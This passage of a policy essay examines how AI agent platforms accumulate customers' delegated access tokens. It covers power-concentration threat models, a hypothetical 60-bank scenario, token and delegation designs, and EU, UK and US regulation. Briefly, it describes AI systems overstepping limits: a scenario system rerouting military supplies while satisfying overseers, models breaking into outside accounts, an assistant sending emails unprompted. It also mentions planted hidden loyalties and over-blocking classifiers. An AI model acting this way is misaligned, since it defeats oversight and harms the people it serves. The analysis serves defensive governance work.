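The loss of skills could begin before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over, and then have to use AI because nobody else is trained. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the idea to software companies, which may fit their tests, tools, working methods and staff skills to one AI platform. Such a company could own all its code and still have trouble changing it without that platform. In *Prioritization of Risks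 from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant imagined people handing their key decisions to tools from the same two companies until they could no longer think critically. All of this is reasoning about incentives, without measurements of how quickly organizations lose knowledge of their old procedures.

According to 80,000 Hours, secrecy, the speed of events and biased AI advisers could keep people from noticing that someone was misusing a provider's access. In the Apex story, citizens ask their personal assistants about the merger, and the assistants, most of them built by the two merging companies, defend it. The tests by Lamerton and Roger give this concern some support. Outside testers were better at detecting a small model's hidden loyalty once they knew whom it favored, but their detection rate stayed low overall.

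In one real case, in mid-2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that could degrade a model's answers, without telling the user, when someone appeared to be using it to train a competing system. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, describes the episode. Anthropic reversed course after researchers objected. A provider can therefore single out some of its users for worse service, but in this case public criticism was enough to stop it once the policy was known.

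The arguments that this power could become permanent assume much more advanced automation. 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did the work and the fighting, and that AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator died. Stead and Hobbs add that rulers and chief executives have always needed generals, officials or board members who could turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could replace these people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company or country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing enormous numbers of patents or shaping regulation in its own favor.

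Holding access tokens does not by itself create any of these mechanisms. A platform with access to every company's payroll could cause chaos and might extract large concessions, but the police would still take orders from the government. Accumulated access could therefore help someone gain power, but keeping it would require something else, most likely automated force or an economy that no longer needed most people's work.

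### Company leaders, governments and AI systems

These accounts differ in who ends up in command, and each possible holder faces different obstacles.

#### A company's leaders

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model before anyone outside knows what it can do. Over time they use it to pursue their own aims. *AI Integrity* (2026) explains why ordinary security might not stop them. Senior leaders can often override security controls, and they can give plausible reasons for unusual access. Junior engineers who work directly on training are also a risk, because they can reach the data and weights without drawing as much attention as an executive would.

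Today, an executive who wanted to misuse customers' access tokens would need help from the engineers who run the token store, and any of them could refuse or call a journalist. That protection weakens as AI agents take over the engineers' work. The most useful thing to know about a provider may be how many people would have to cooperate to misuse its access secretly, which an outside auditor could count.

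#### A government that commands the company

A government can compel a provider openly, as the June 2026 shutdown showed, and in many countries it can forbid the provider from telling its customers about the order. It also has police and an army, so it could do more with the access than a company could. A tax authority or security service that directed a large agent platform could read opponents' mail or freeze their payments without sending anyone to their offices.

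Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War a "warning shot" for such risks. The government tried to force Anthropic to change its terms. But Anthropic refused and kept most of its business, and a court ruled for it on the broader measures, so the case is also evidence that a determined company can resist. The outcome might have been different if the government had made its demand in secret.

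Measures to stop one group from seizing power can help another group seize it. For example, 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

#### The AI system itself

An AI system could hold this power itself, without anyone taking control of the provider. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a scenario in which a defense ministry gives an AI system access to its inventories, purchasing, transport and budgets. The system starts to reroute supplies according to its own assessment of threats and gives explanations that satisfy its overseers. After six months, the ministry can't easily override it without disrupting operations, and a military unit in the field runs short of supplies.

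The system in that story needn't want power for its own sake. Sienicki and Sienicki note that more resources and freedom of action can help with many different goals, so a system might seek them to complete its task, though they add that not every capable system would. The July 2026 incidents, in which AI models under test broke into outside accounts, make it plausible that an agent would go beyond the access it had been given. They don't show an agent keeping access when people tried to remove it.

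*Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that one side can lose control without another gaining it. For example, a provider and all its customers could lose control of the same agents together. The provider's staff would then be on the customers' side and could shut the agents down. Customers lack that protection if the provider's own leaders are responsible for the loss of control.

### Objections and replies

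#### Customers can revoke their access

A provider that abused its customers' trust could lose all its access in a day. Salesforce cut off Drift's tokens for hundreds of customers in a single step, and Notion stopped using Fireworks AI overnight, both without needing anyone's permission.

Revocation works well for customers who know about the problem and can manage without the service. Secret steering makes the problem harder to notice, and the loss of skills makes the service harder to do without. A single firm can hire people from its competitors or move to another provider that has room, but if thousands tried in the same week, they would compete for the same staff and computing power. The ability to revoke access is still a strong objection for most firms today, and it would stay strong if firms kept enough trained people to run their essential work by hand.

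#### Rival suppliers and open-weight models offer a way out

80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that power will stay distributed. AI research may not produce a runaway lead, competitors may catch up, and commercial competition may give everyone access to good models. Firms can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. The best of these are some months behind the leading closed models but are good enough for most office work.

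*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that people must be able in practice to understand a decision, negotiate terms, change providers or get a review, and that "the theoretical presence of another product in the market" doesn't give them that ability. An open-weight model also solves only part of the problem. Nobody can remotely switch off a firm's own copy, but if the firm still connects it to company accounts through a shared agent platform, whoever controls the platform keeps the same access.

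Konwinski wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to work on advanced AI outside the big companies. He compares it to the open protocols that kept telephone and computer companies from closing the early internet, but concedes that it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. It would give researchers an alternative, but a bank or hospital would still need someone to run its agents.

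#### Firms obey contracts and courts

Providers have strong reasons to keep their promises, since customers, shareholders and judges can punish them if they don't. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that even if corporations run by AI systems came to control much of the economy, people would still elect representatives and regulate AI.

A provider's obedience to the law protects customers only if the law protects them. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled its two newest models to comply with an order. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the vote alone would be enough. Politicians might keep the final decision while relying on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones mean.

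Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a deeper version of the objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He complains that in accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organize and fight back. People also tend to resist technology when they feel someone is forcing it on them. Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered that companies would spend their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

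Recent events support Jedlička's argument. When governments and companies withdrew access or lost data, customers left, Anthropic and others sued, and members of Congress from both parties demanded explanations. But those people could still work without the service in dispute. Jedlička's list of social forces also includes lock-in, which would make resistance harder, so his argument is a reason to think the future is less predictable, but not that it is safe.

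#### Dispersing powerful AI has its own dangers

Fewer providers are easier to supervise, because a regulator can place inspectors in five companies but not in 5,000. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that a single developer would have no competitor pressing it to neglect safety, and that fewer people could use advanced models to make biological weapons. But it argues that regulation and international agreements could reduce those dangers too, and that a race to become the single developer might encourage the recklessness that a monopoly is supposed to prevent. Konwinski adds that safety improves when many capable people can look for mistakes, as it did in medicine and aviation.

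Much of this disagreement is about who may build and run dangerous models, not who holds customers' permissions. A country could license three developers and inspect them closely while thousands of firms still stored their own tokens. The case for a few well-supervised token stores therefore has to rest on ordinary security, not the risk of biological weapons. The respectable argument for them is that a large provider guards credentials better than a small firm does.

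### Sixty banks on one agent platform

Banking is a hard test for the theory, because banks keep careful records and answer to strict regulators. Suppose 60 mid-sized banks in one country use the same platform. Its agents prepare payments and assess business loans, and bank employees approve the results. Someone gains control of the platform and wants to weaken a few critical news companies.

| Step | Status | Basis |
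|---|---|---|
| Agents prepare payments and loan decisions, and employees approve them | Documented in part | UK financial firms already automated some decisions in 2024, but reported very few fully autonomous uses |
| Sixty banks choose the same platform | Plausible | Banks already share a few cloud and model suppliers; nobody publishes figures for agent platforms |
| Approval becomes routine, and banks cut the staff who did the work | Plausible | People approve most permission requests they see; nobody has measured the loss of skills |
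| An executive or official takes command of the agents | Plausible | The US government has forced a developer to withdraw models; no public case involves secret control of customers' agents |
| The agents delay the news companies' payments and mark down their loan applications | Plausible for weeks, speculative for years | Researchers have planted hidden behavior in small models; audits and complaints would give banks many chances to find it |
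| The banks find out but give in to a threat to shut the agents off | Speculative | No public case shows many customers obeying such a threat |
| The government can't undo the damage | Speculative | This would require a government that depended on the platform or was itself giving the orders |

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests that a bank may refuse to let an outside agent sign transactions but still use agents to prepare instructions, gather evidence and watch for exceptions. Requiring a human signature protects against a strange payment much better than against a loan file that makes a sound company look slightly risky, because the employee who signs has no information beyond the file.

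Keeping the 60 banks' systems apart wouldn't help much either. Nagaraj (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, models how failures spread among agents that depend on each other. A failure dies out after a few agents if their connections are below a certain threshold, but can spread through the network if they are above it. Separating the agents, or making them different enough that one attack doesn't work on all of them, limits this spread. But if the agents all run on the same model, a fault in that model reaches every bank without having to spread between them. Nagaraj concludes that only preventing the fault or removing the shared dependence lowers this remaining risk. The analysis is mathematical, so it describes how such a failure would behave but not how often one would occur.

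The strength of the threat to shut the agents off depends on how many people the banks have kept. Suppose each bank once employed 50 people who together prepared 2,000 payment files a day, and three years later only ten remain. Without the agents, those ten could prepare 400 files a day, and the backlog would grow by 1,600 a day. One bank that wanted to leave could probably find another 40 trained people, but all 60 banks leaving at once would need 2,400, and nobody would have trained any for three years. The country's payments wouldn't stop, because the banks would prepare urgent ones first and some could move to another platform, but the threat might still work against all 60 banks even if one bank alone could defy it.

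Supervisors could interrupt the sequence earlier. An official who compared loan decisions across all the banks would notice the pattern of decisions against the news companies long before any single bank did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicts that major AI providers will come under the UK's regime for critical suppliers to the financial sector by the end of 2026. It also warns that regulators' tools for system-wide risk were designed for human failures and don't cover failures that arise from interactions between agents.

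Even after the banks gave in, a government with working courts and police could order the platform to reverse the change, replace its managers or take it over. An executive's control would probably last only if the government's own offices also ran on the platform, as the council's did in the Apex story. If the government took over the platform, its officials would hold the access of all 60 banks.

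## Technical limits on delegated access

Anyone who took over the agent platform used by the 60 banks would gain much less if it could make only that day's approved payments and had no lasting access to the accounts. Engineers can get closer to that limit by making stolen tokens less useful, keeping credentials away from the provider, and making misuse easier to prove and stop.

### Tokens that are harder to reuse

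Developers often give an agent a long-lived key because that is the fastest way to get it working, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also often leave unprotected copies of these keys in configuration files and logs.

Giving tokens a short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works. If a thief copies a platform's one-hour tokens at noon, they all expire by one o'clock. Tokens with no expiry keep working even after staff shut the thief out of the platform, until someone revokes them, which in the Drift case took 12 days from the first misuse. But if the refresh tokens are in the same store, the thief can renew the access, and even without renewal, an hour is long enough for a program to copy a mailbox.

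Another method ties the token to one machine. Under the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession standard, the program keeps a private key and signs every request with it. The service rejects a token that arrives without a valid signature, so a copy found in a log is useless. An intruder who controls the machine can still make it sign requests. On an agent platform, the machine belongs to the platform, so this method stops outsiders who copy a token but not the platform's own staff or someone who has broken into the platform.

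### Credentials that stay with the customer

A customer can avoid handing over tokens by running a broker, a small program that holds the credentials. The agent sends the broker a request for each task, and the broker checks the request against the customer's rules before carrying it out or issuing a short-lived permission. Project Navi, a small company, proposed a version for software-development agents in a comment to NIST. Its design runs the untrusted agent, the broker and the program with real privileges in separate containers, which are isolated environments on a computer, and gives the agent "capability leases" instead of credentials.

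A thief who broke into the agent platform would then find no tokens to copy. But the thief could still send requests through the agent, and the broker would grant any that the rules allowed. The customer also has to maintain the broker, and a ten-person firm may do that badly.

For irreversible actions, the firm can require a second approval from someone who doesn't control the agent. This protection fails if one agent holds both approvers' tokens, as the AuthorityLens example showed. It also fails if people tire of the requests and approve them without looking. An employee who gives 15 seconds to each of 400 requests a day spends 100 minutes on them. If only five are irreversible and the firm sends just those for approval, the employee can spend 20 minutes on each in the same total time.

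An approval has to apply to one exact request. Bucci describes a system that signed the permission and the request separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. Using one signature for both fixed this. Even then, if the provider's software draws the approval screen, an intruder could show the employee a $4,000 payment and submit a $40,000 one for signature. Showing the details on a device that the provider doesn't control would prevent this.

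### Logs and revocation

A provider that has misused its access could also edit the log. To make this detectable, each log entry can include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint. The provider could still rewrite the whole log, so the customer needs to save a recent fingerprint somewhere else. The provider can also leave out an event, so the customer needs to compare the log with the bank's records.

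In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu propose that investigators should be able to trace any action back through each delegation to the person who first gave permission. Short-lived agents make this difficult because their records may disappear with them. Even a complete log helps only after the agent has acted, and it may not show whether someone steered the agent.

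Fast revocation limits the damage once somebody notices a problem. Bucci and Lu point out that some revocations will inevitably arrive while an agent is acting, such as in the middle of a payment, so services need a rule about whether to complete actions already under way. The draft also recommends that a service refuse any action it can't confirm is authorized, even during a network outage. This prevents an agent from using a revoked permission while the checking system is down, but a failure of that system also stops every agent that relies on it. Bucci allows exceptions for cases such as emergency access, where refusing could do more harm.

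### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) combines many of these ideas in a design meant to let an online service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and what that person has allowed it to do. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one site with an account from another. The company that confirms their identity, such as Google, is called an OpenID Provider.

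The agent carries three tokens:

| Token | What it contains | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the person, as in an ordinary sign-in | The OpenID Provider signs it |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems | The user registers the agent with the OpenID Provider; the agent's owner controls its keys |
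| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, limits on the task, and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation; optionally, the agent's goal and an address for logs | The person who delegates signs it |

The user signs in, registers the agent and signs the delegation token. The agent then presents its credentials to a service such as an online shop. The shop checks the signatures and confirms that the delegation token refers to this user and this agent and is still valid. It can ask the OpenID Provider to verify the tokens.

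An agent's stated limitations can matter as much as its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent signs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary login. The portal shows it everything, including a specialist's video that the agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the agent had instead signed in with a token that identified it as text-only, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video.

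People prefer to state the limits in a delegation token in ordinary language, but the paper describes such instructions as too ambiguous to enforce directly. Instead, a model translates them into exact rules, the person reviews the rules, and conventional software enforces them. For example, a user might let an agent edit everything about one project except the financial folders, and the model would list the folders by name. The model could mistranslate, an attacker could trick it into writing broader rules, and a busy reviewer could miss either problem. The paper leaves testing this step to future work.

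It also describes how one agent could pass its limits to another. For example, a project-management agent sends an accounting agent a request and a description of what the accounting agent may do. The accounting agent replies with a precise interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and the user or the project-management agent approves it. This helps catch misunderstandings, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest accounting agent unless the system holding the data also enforced the limit.

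The person's signature is the strongest part of the design and probably the hardest to preserve. Few office workers have their own signing keys, so a platform's operator would be tempted to sign for them, and anyone who controlled the platform could then sign anything in their names. The paper also suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could act as the OpenID Provider without any change for users. One company would then run the agent, vouch for it and confirm whom it represents.

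### One invoice for $4,000

Suppose a firm has $300,000 in its bank account and owes a supplier $4,000. If its agent has standing permission to make payments, anyone who takes over that permission can send the whole $300,000 to any account until someone revokes the permission.

The firm could instead sign a permission for a single payment of $4,000 to the supplier's account number, valid from 2 to 3 p.m. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for this, but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests supports this much detail.

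The firm's main agent checks the invoice and passes the payment to a sub-agent that deals with banks, adding a signed restriction so that the permission works only from 2:10 to 2:20 and only with the sub-agent's private key. Passing on only part of one's access is called attenuation. The sub-agent gets no access to the firm's mailbox or other invoices. If it changes the sum from $4,000 to $40,000, the firm's signature no longer matches and the bank refuses the payment. The bank also has to mark the permission as used, or the sub-agent could submit it ten times and pay the supplier $40,000 in total.

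Forbidding the main agent to pass on any of its access would be simpler, but Bucci warns that such bans lead people and programs to share whole credentials, because they have no way to share only part of their access.

| What the thief controls | Standing grant over the account | Permission for one invoice |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Up to $300,000, sent to anyone | Nothing without the sub-agent's key |
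| The sub-agent, from 2:10 to 2:20 | Up to $300,000, sent to anyone | The power to make or block one $4,000 payment to the supplier |
| The invoice, before payment | The forged sum, if the agent believes it | The forged sum, if the firm believes it |

The last row shows the main weakness of narrow permissions. If a thief changes the account number on an invoice and the firm doesn't notice, the firm will sign a permission that is narrowly limited but still pays the thief. Comparing the account number with the one used in earlier payments to the same supplier would help more than any improvement to the token.

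The firm also has to decide whether a person signs each of the 40 daily invoices or a program signs them automatically. Automatic signing is more convenient, but it gives the program standing authority over the account, so the firm must protect the program as carefully as the token it replaced.

### What has become standard

Most of the parts in this example exist separately, but no standards body appears to have adopted the three-token scheme as a whole. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession against token theft and cites Rich Authorization Requests as a way to narrow permissions. It describes work on Transaction Tokens, a specification for carrying limits along a chain of agents, as still exploratory. Another specification, AuthZEN, gives programs a common way to check with a separate service whether an action is allowed, so a customer could keep that decision on its own machines.

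NIST began its own work on agents in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can predict what an agent will need, and how an agent could prove that it has authority for a particular action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project page from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as open for comments. The center is using the comments to decide what the project should cover and whether to build a demonstration.

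NIST's work on tokens in general is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting them from misuse. The guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud companies on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation has published problem statements and requirements, but no ratified standard for agents. Bucci and Lu label their document a pre-draft, and its abstract is still placeholder text. Bucci asks standards groups to make services check authority at the time of each action, including whether the person who granted it can still change or withdraw it. Without this check, an agent might keep paying bills for an owner who has fallen into a coma, because its tokens are still valid and nobody can revoke them.

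Deployment is probably further behind than the standards. In a March filing to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between the detailed control that people and agents expect and what organizations have deployed. Intelligence official Doug Cossa said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that even the US government has no common system for establishing the identity of AI agents across its agencies.

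### Who should set the limits

All these designs need someone to decide what an agent may do. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the organization using the agent should decide, because it has to answer for the result. The model's provider may know the model best, but it usually lacks the facts that determine whether a particular action is acceptable.

Suppose an agent is about to send case documents to an outside law firm. The provider can't tell whether the client has approved that firm, whether the receiving account is business or personal, or whether anyone authorized the transfer for this case. The same problem arises when an agent gives a contractor emergency access to a computer system, since only the organization knows who may grant the exception and when it should end. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable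 for AI systems they didn't fully control.

The proposed remedy is a customer-owned record of each action from start to finish. It shows whether the rules allowed the action, who approved it, what the agent assumed and what happened. Because the record is separate from any provider's software, the customer could change providers without losing its rules or evidence.

Wang argues that providers should decide whether to release a model and whether it may use dangerous tools, because they may be the only ones able to detect a dangerous ability before release. When an action involves both that kind of danger and the customer's own business, Wang would require the provider and the customer to agree.

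The five objections that the paper answers leave out another good reason for providers to keep their own safeguards. The paper assumes that the organization using an agent bears the consequences, but when a firm uses agents to defraud pensioners, its victims suffer most of the harm. When Microsoft cut off the Israeli defense unit, it enforced a limit that its customer had reason to ignore. A provider may also recognize an attack it has already seen at other customers.

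These safeguards have drawbacks. After the June shutdown, Anthropic's new classifier blocked some harmless requests, and a customer's approval wouldn't have changed that. Still, a provider that can only refuse to help with an action has much less power than one that can carry it out. If both the customer's system and the provider's model must approve a payment, neither can make it alone. This would better protect the customer against theft and some kinds of steering, but it wouldn't stop the provider from withdrawing its service, because a provider that may refuse one request can refuse them all.

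Wang rates the two approaches on criteria such as context and portability, but the ratings are Wang's own judgments, and Wang acknowledges being closer to the proposed design than to its competitors. Wang also says the case for the design would be weaker if firms that use several AI suppliers found one provider's built-in records good enough for approvals and audits, since there would be less need for a separate system.

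### Switching and running one's own model

A customer needs a working alternative to be protected if a provider withdraws its service. A firm that changes agent platforms can't transfer its access tokens, because services issue them to a particular application. Employees or an administrator have to grant access again. If the firm keeps its credentials in its own broker, it only has to allow the new agent to make requests through that broker. Keeping credentials on the customer's side therefore protects against dependency on a provider as well as theft.

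Testing a replacement model is harder to avoid. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has 20 workflows and needs three days to test each one with a new model. One engineer would need 60 working days, which is too long if the firm loses its model overnight. The firm could instead keep its four most important workflows ready for a second model. Repeating those tests four times a year as the models change would take 48 working days annually. A critical business may find that worthwhile, but many firms probably won't pay for it until after a bad outage.

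A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the risk of a remote shutdown and keeps its documents away from outside inference providers. South and colleagues note that such a firm could still use authenticated delegation, with its own identity system instead of an outside one.

The firm uses a somewhat less capable model and takes on work that a provider would otherwise do, such as replacing a faulty model and screening for malicious instructions. It also has to pay for machines that are idle at night. Suppose a suitable server costs $20 an hour, or $175,200 a year, and a hosted model costs two cents per task. The server would be cheaper only above 24,000 tasks a day, before counting the cost of the people who maintain it. These prices are invented too, but the fixed cost is a real obstacle for small firms.

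Renting an open-weight model is a compromise. A company such as Fireworks can run the model for a firm, which can later change suppliers more easily because moving the same model to another host avoids most of the retesting. But the host still receives the firm's data, so the firm is no safer from a breach there.

### Narrow permissions still add up

Suppose 5,000 firms use one agent platform, and each gives it 40 permissions a day like the one for the $4,000 invoice. The platform handles $800 million in payments a day. If each permission lasts an hour and the firms spread them over an eight-hour day, about 25,000 are valid at any moment, covering $100 million in payments. An intruder could delay all of those payments but couldn't redirect them. The platform also influences which invoices its agents put forward first and how the agents describe those invoices to the people who approve payments.

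The tokens wouldn't show how much authority a platform has accumulated, because each service checks one permission at a time. A bank could cap the total that a platform moves per hour across all the bank's customers. This would slow down a thief, but it might also block legitimate payments on the last day of the month. A platform that worked with 50 banks could also stay under the cap at each.

The company that runs the permission system may itself become the new center of power. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID Provider could follow agents from service to service and become "a potential single point of surveillance". Verifiable credentials, a different kind of signed document, would reduce this risk because a service can check them without going through one central company. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested ways to renew and revoke access, which developers would have to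 rebuild for verifiable credentials. A customer might therefore have to choose between more privacy and faster revocation.

The keys that sign permissions are even more valuable than the tokens. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo warns that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect, because the forged tokens look legitimate. The hackers who obtained Microsoft's key in 2023 used it to forge such tokens. A thief with a signing key can write broad permissions instead of collecting narrow ones. Requiring a separate signature from each user would limit the damage, but only if services didn't rely on the same company to tell them which key belonged to which user.

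AI suppliers are already starting to sell systems that control agents' permissions. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has added controls over agents' identity and authority to its safety platform (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*). Okta sells similar central control over connectors. A firm that used one of these systems could change its AI model every month and still depend on the system's provider to approve its agents' actions. If 5,000 firms used the same system, its provider could stop all their agents by refusing to issue permissions, even if it had never held a token for any of their accounts.

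## Laws and policy proposals to limit concentration of delegated access

No law in the EU, the UK or the US appears to limit how many organizations' permissions one company may hold. The closest are financial rules that let regulators supervise suppliers that many banks depend on, and competition rules that make it easier to leave a large provider.

### Suppliers that banks depend on

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before such a firm hands a critical function to a technology supplier, it has to consider whether it could replace that supplier and whether it already relies on it too heavily. The firm also needs a plan for leaving the supplier, but it may still decide to accept the dependence.

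EU authorities can supervise a supplier directly once they designate it as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets start with financial firms' registers of their technology suppliers. They then apply the four criteria mentioned in Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025): how much harm the supplier's failure would do, how important its financial customers are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's Lead Overseer, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

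The EU's first list of critical ICT providers under DORA, from November 2025, has 19 suppliers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes them as large cloud companies, data-center operators, telecommunications companies and specialists in financial technology. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that the list includes AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but no company on the list does so as its main business.

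OpenAI and Anthropic could qualify in future, since DORA covers suppliers of software and data analysis. But the registers may understate how much banks use them. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud has a contract with Amazon, so Anthropic may appear in the bank's register only as a subcontractor, if at all.

A Lead Overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations aren't binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it. That would be hard to do if hundreds of banks couldn't replace the supplier.

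In the UK, the Treasury decides whether to designate a supplier as a critical third party after the financial regulators recommend it. The Treasury expects each case to take about six months (HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024)). The regime covers suppliers whose failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it (FCA's *Critical third parties*). The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and cover local companies belonging to AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026)).

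Again, none of the four is mainly an AI developer. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. More designations should follow, but Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* notes that the UK's timetable is indicative, unlike the EU's fixed deadlines.

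Designated suppliers in the UK must test how they would cope with severe disruptions and report serious incidents to regulators and affected firms. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* adds that regulators can order a review by outside experts and that banks remain responsible for what they outsource. Prompt reporting would have helped customers of Fireworks AI, who learned in stages over a month what intruders had taken.

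These powers can make a supplier safer without reducing concentration. They could even increase it if banks prefer suppliers that regulators inspect. The UK rules guard against this by forbidding suppliers from presenting designation as an endorsement.

### Leaving a provider

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud and other hosted computing services a right to switch providers. A contract can require at most two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to help move the customer's data and applications, or up to seven months if a faster move isn't technically feasible. Providers may charge only their costs for the switch, and must do it for free from January 12, 2027.

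These rules probably cover hosted agent platforms, because they apply to software that a provider runs for its customers. The law limits how long a provider can delay a customer who wants to leave, but the customer still has to grant access again and retest its agents, which may take longer than 30 days.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. In June 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that the cloud services AWS and Microsoft's Azure were gatekeepers, although neither met the law's thresholds for users and revenue (The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026)). Gatekeeper status could require the companies to sell services separately and make them work with competitors' products (Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers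 under EU competition law*). By early October, the Commission had a draft decision, which it planned to adopt in November (Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026)).

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished its cloud inquiry in July 2025 without imposing any remedies. The inquiry recommended that the authority use newer powers to investigate whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status", a designation that would let it write binding rules for each company. France's Autorité de la concurrence examined AI agents in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). The French authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic control more than 84% of the sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). The opinion creates no duties, though it may guide later cases.

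In *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI*, Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer separate two dangers: the owner of an operating system may shut out competing agents, or a powerful agent may become a gatekeeper and steer customers unfairly. They find the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) surprisingly well suited to near-term problems. The law doesn't list AI models among the services it covers, but it does list cloud computing, and it can cover an agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine. They explain that companies that control operating systems must let users uninstall an agent that isn't essential, and must give outside agents the same technical access as their own.

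#### The Android decision

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services. According to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026), six of them, including access to the microphone, camera and screen, must be open to any outside app without certification, though the user still has to consent. The other five include centralized access to data from apps and the ability to operate apps through simulated taps and typing. For these, Google may require certification by Google or an approved independent body, on conditions that its own services must also meet. Google has appealed, and its draft terms are due by February 1, 2027.

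The decision spreads delegated access among more companies and probably increases the total. A person who tries three assistants may give three companies permission to read their screen. Bologa supports opening the market but points out that competition doesn't necessarily limit what each company learns about its users. She wants every assistant, including Google's, to be tested on cases such as a calendar invitation containing malicious instructions or a permission the user has withdrawn. She also cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from their account without explicit permission after they told it only to "continue".

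### The White House Accord

The main American initiative is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

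None of these deadlines concerns concentration. All six companies could meet them and still double the number of customer accounts their agents can reach. But the auditors could produce useful evidence if the January standards required them to examine how many customers' credentials a company holds and how many employees would have to cooperate to misuse those credentials.

The emergency export controls that the US government used in June are binding and let it stop a provider, but customers can't use them to limit what a provider does. US antitrust law is also binding, but it is slow. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) notes that regulators in the US and Europe are investigating whether companies could monopolize parts of the AI industry.

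### Treating dominant agents as gatekeepers

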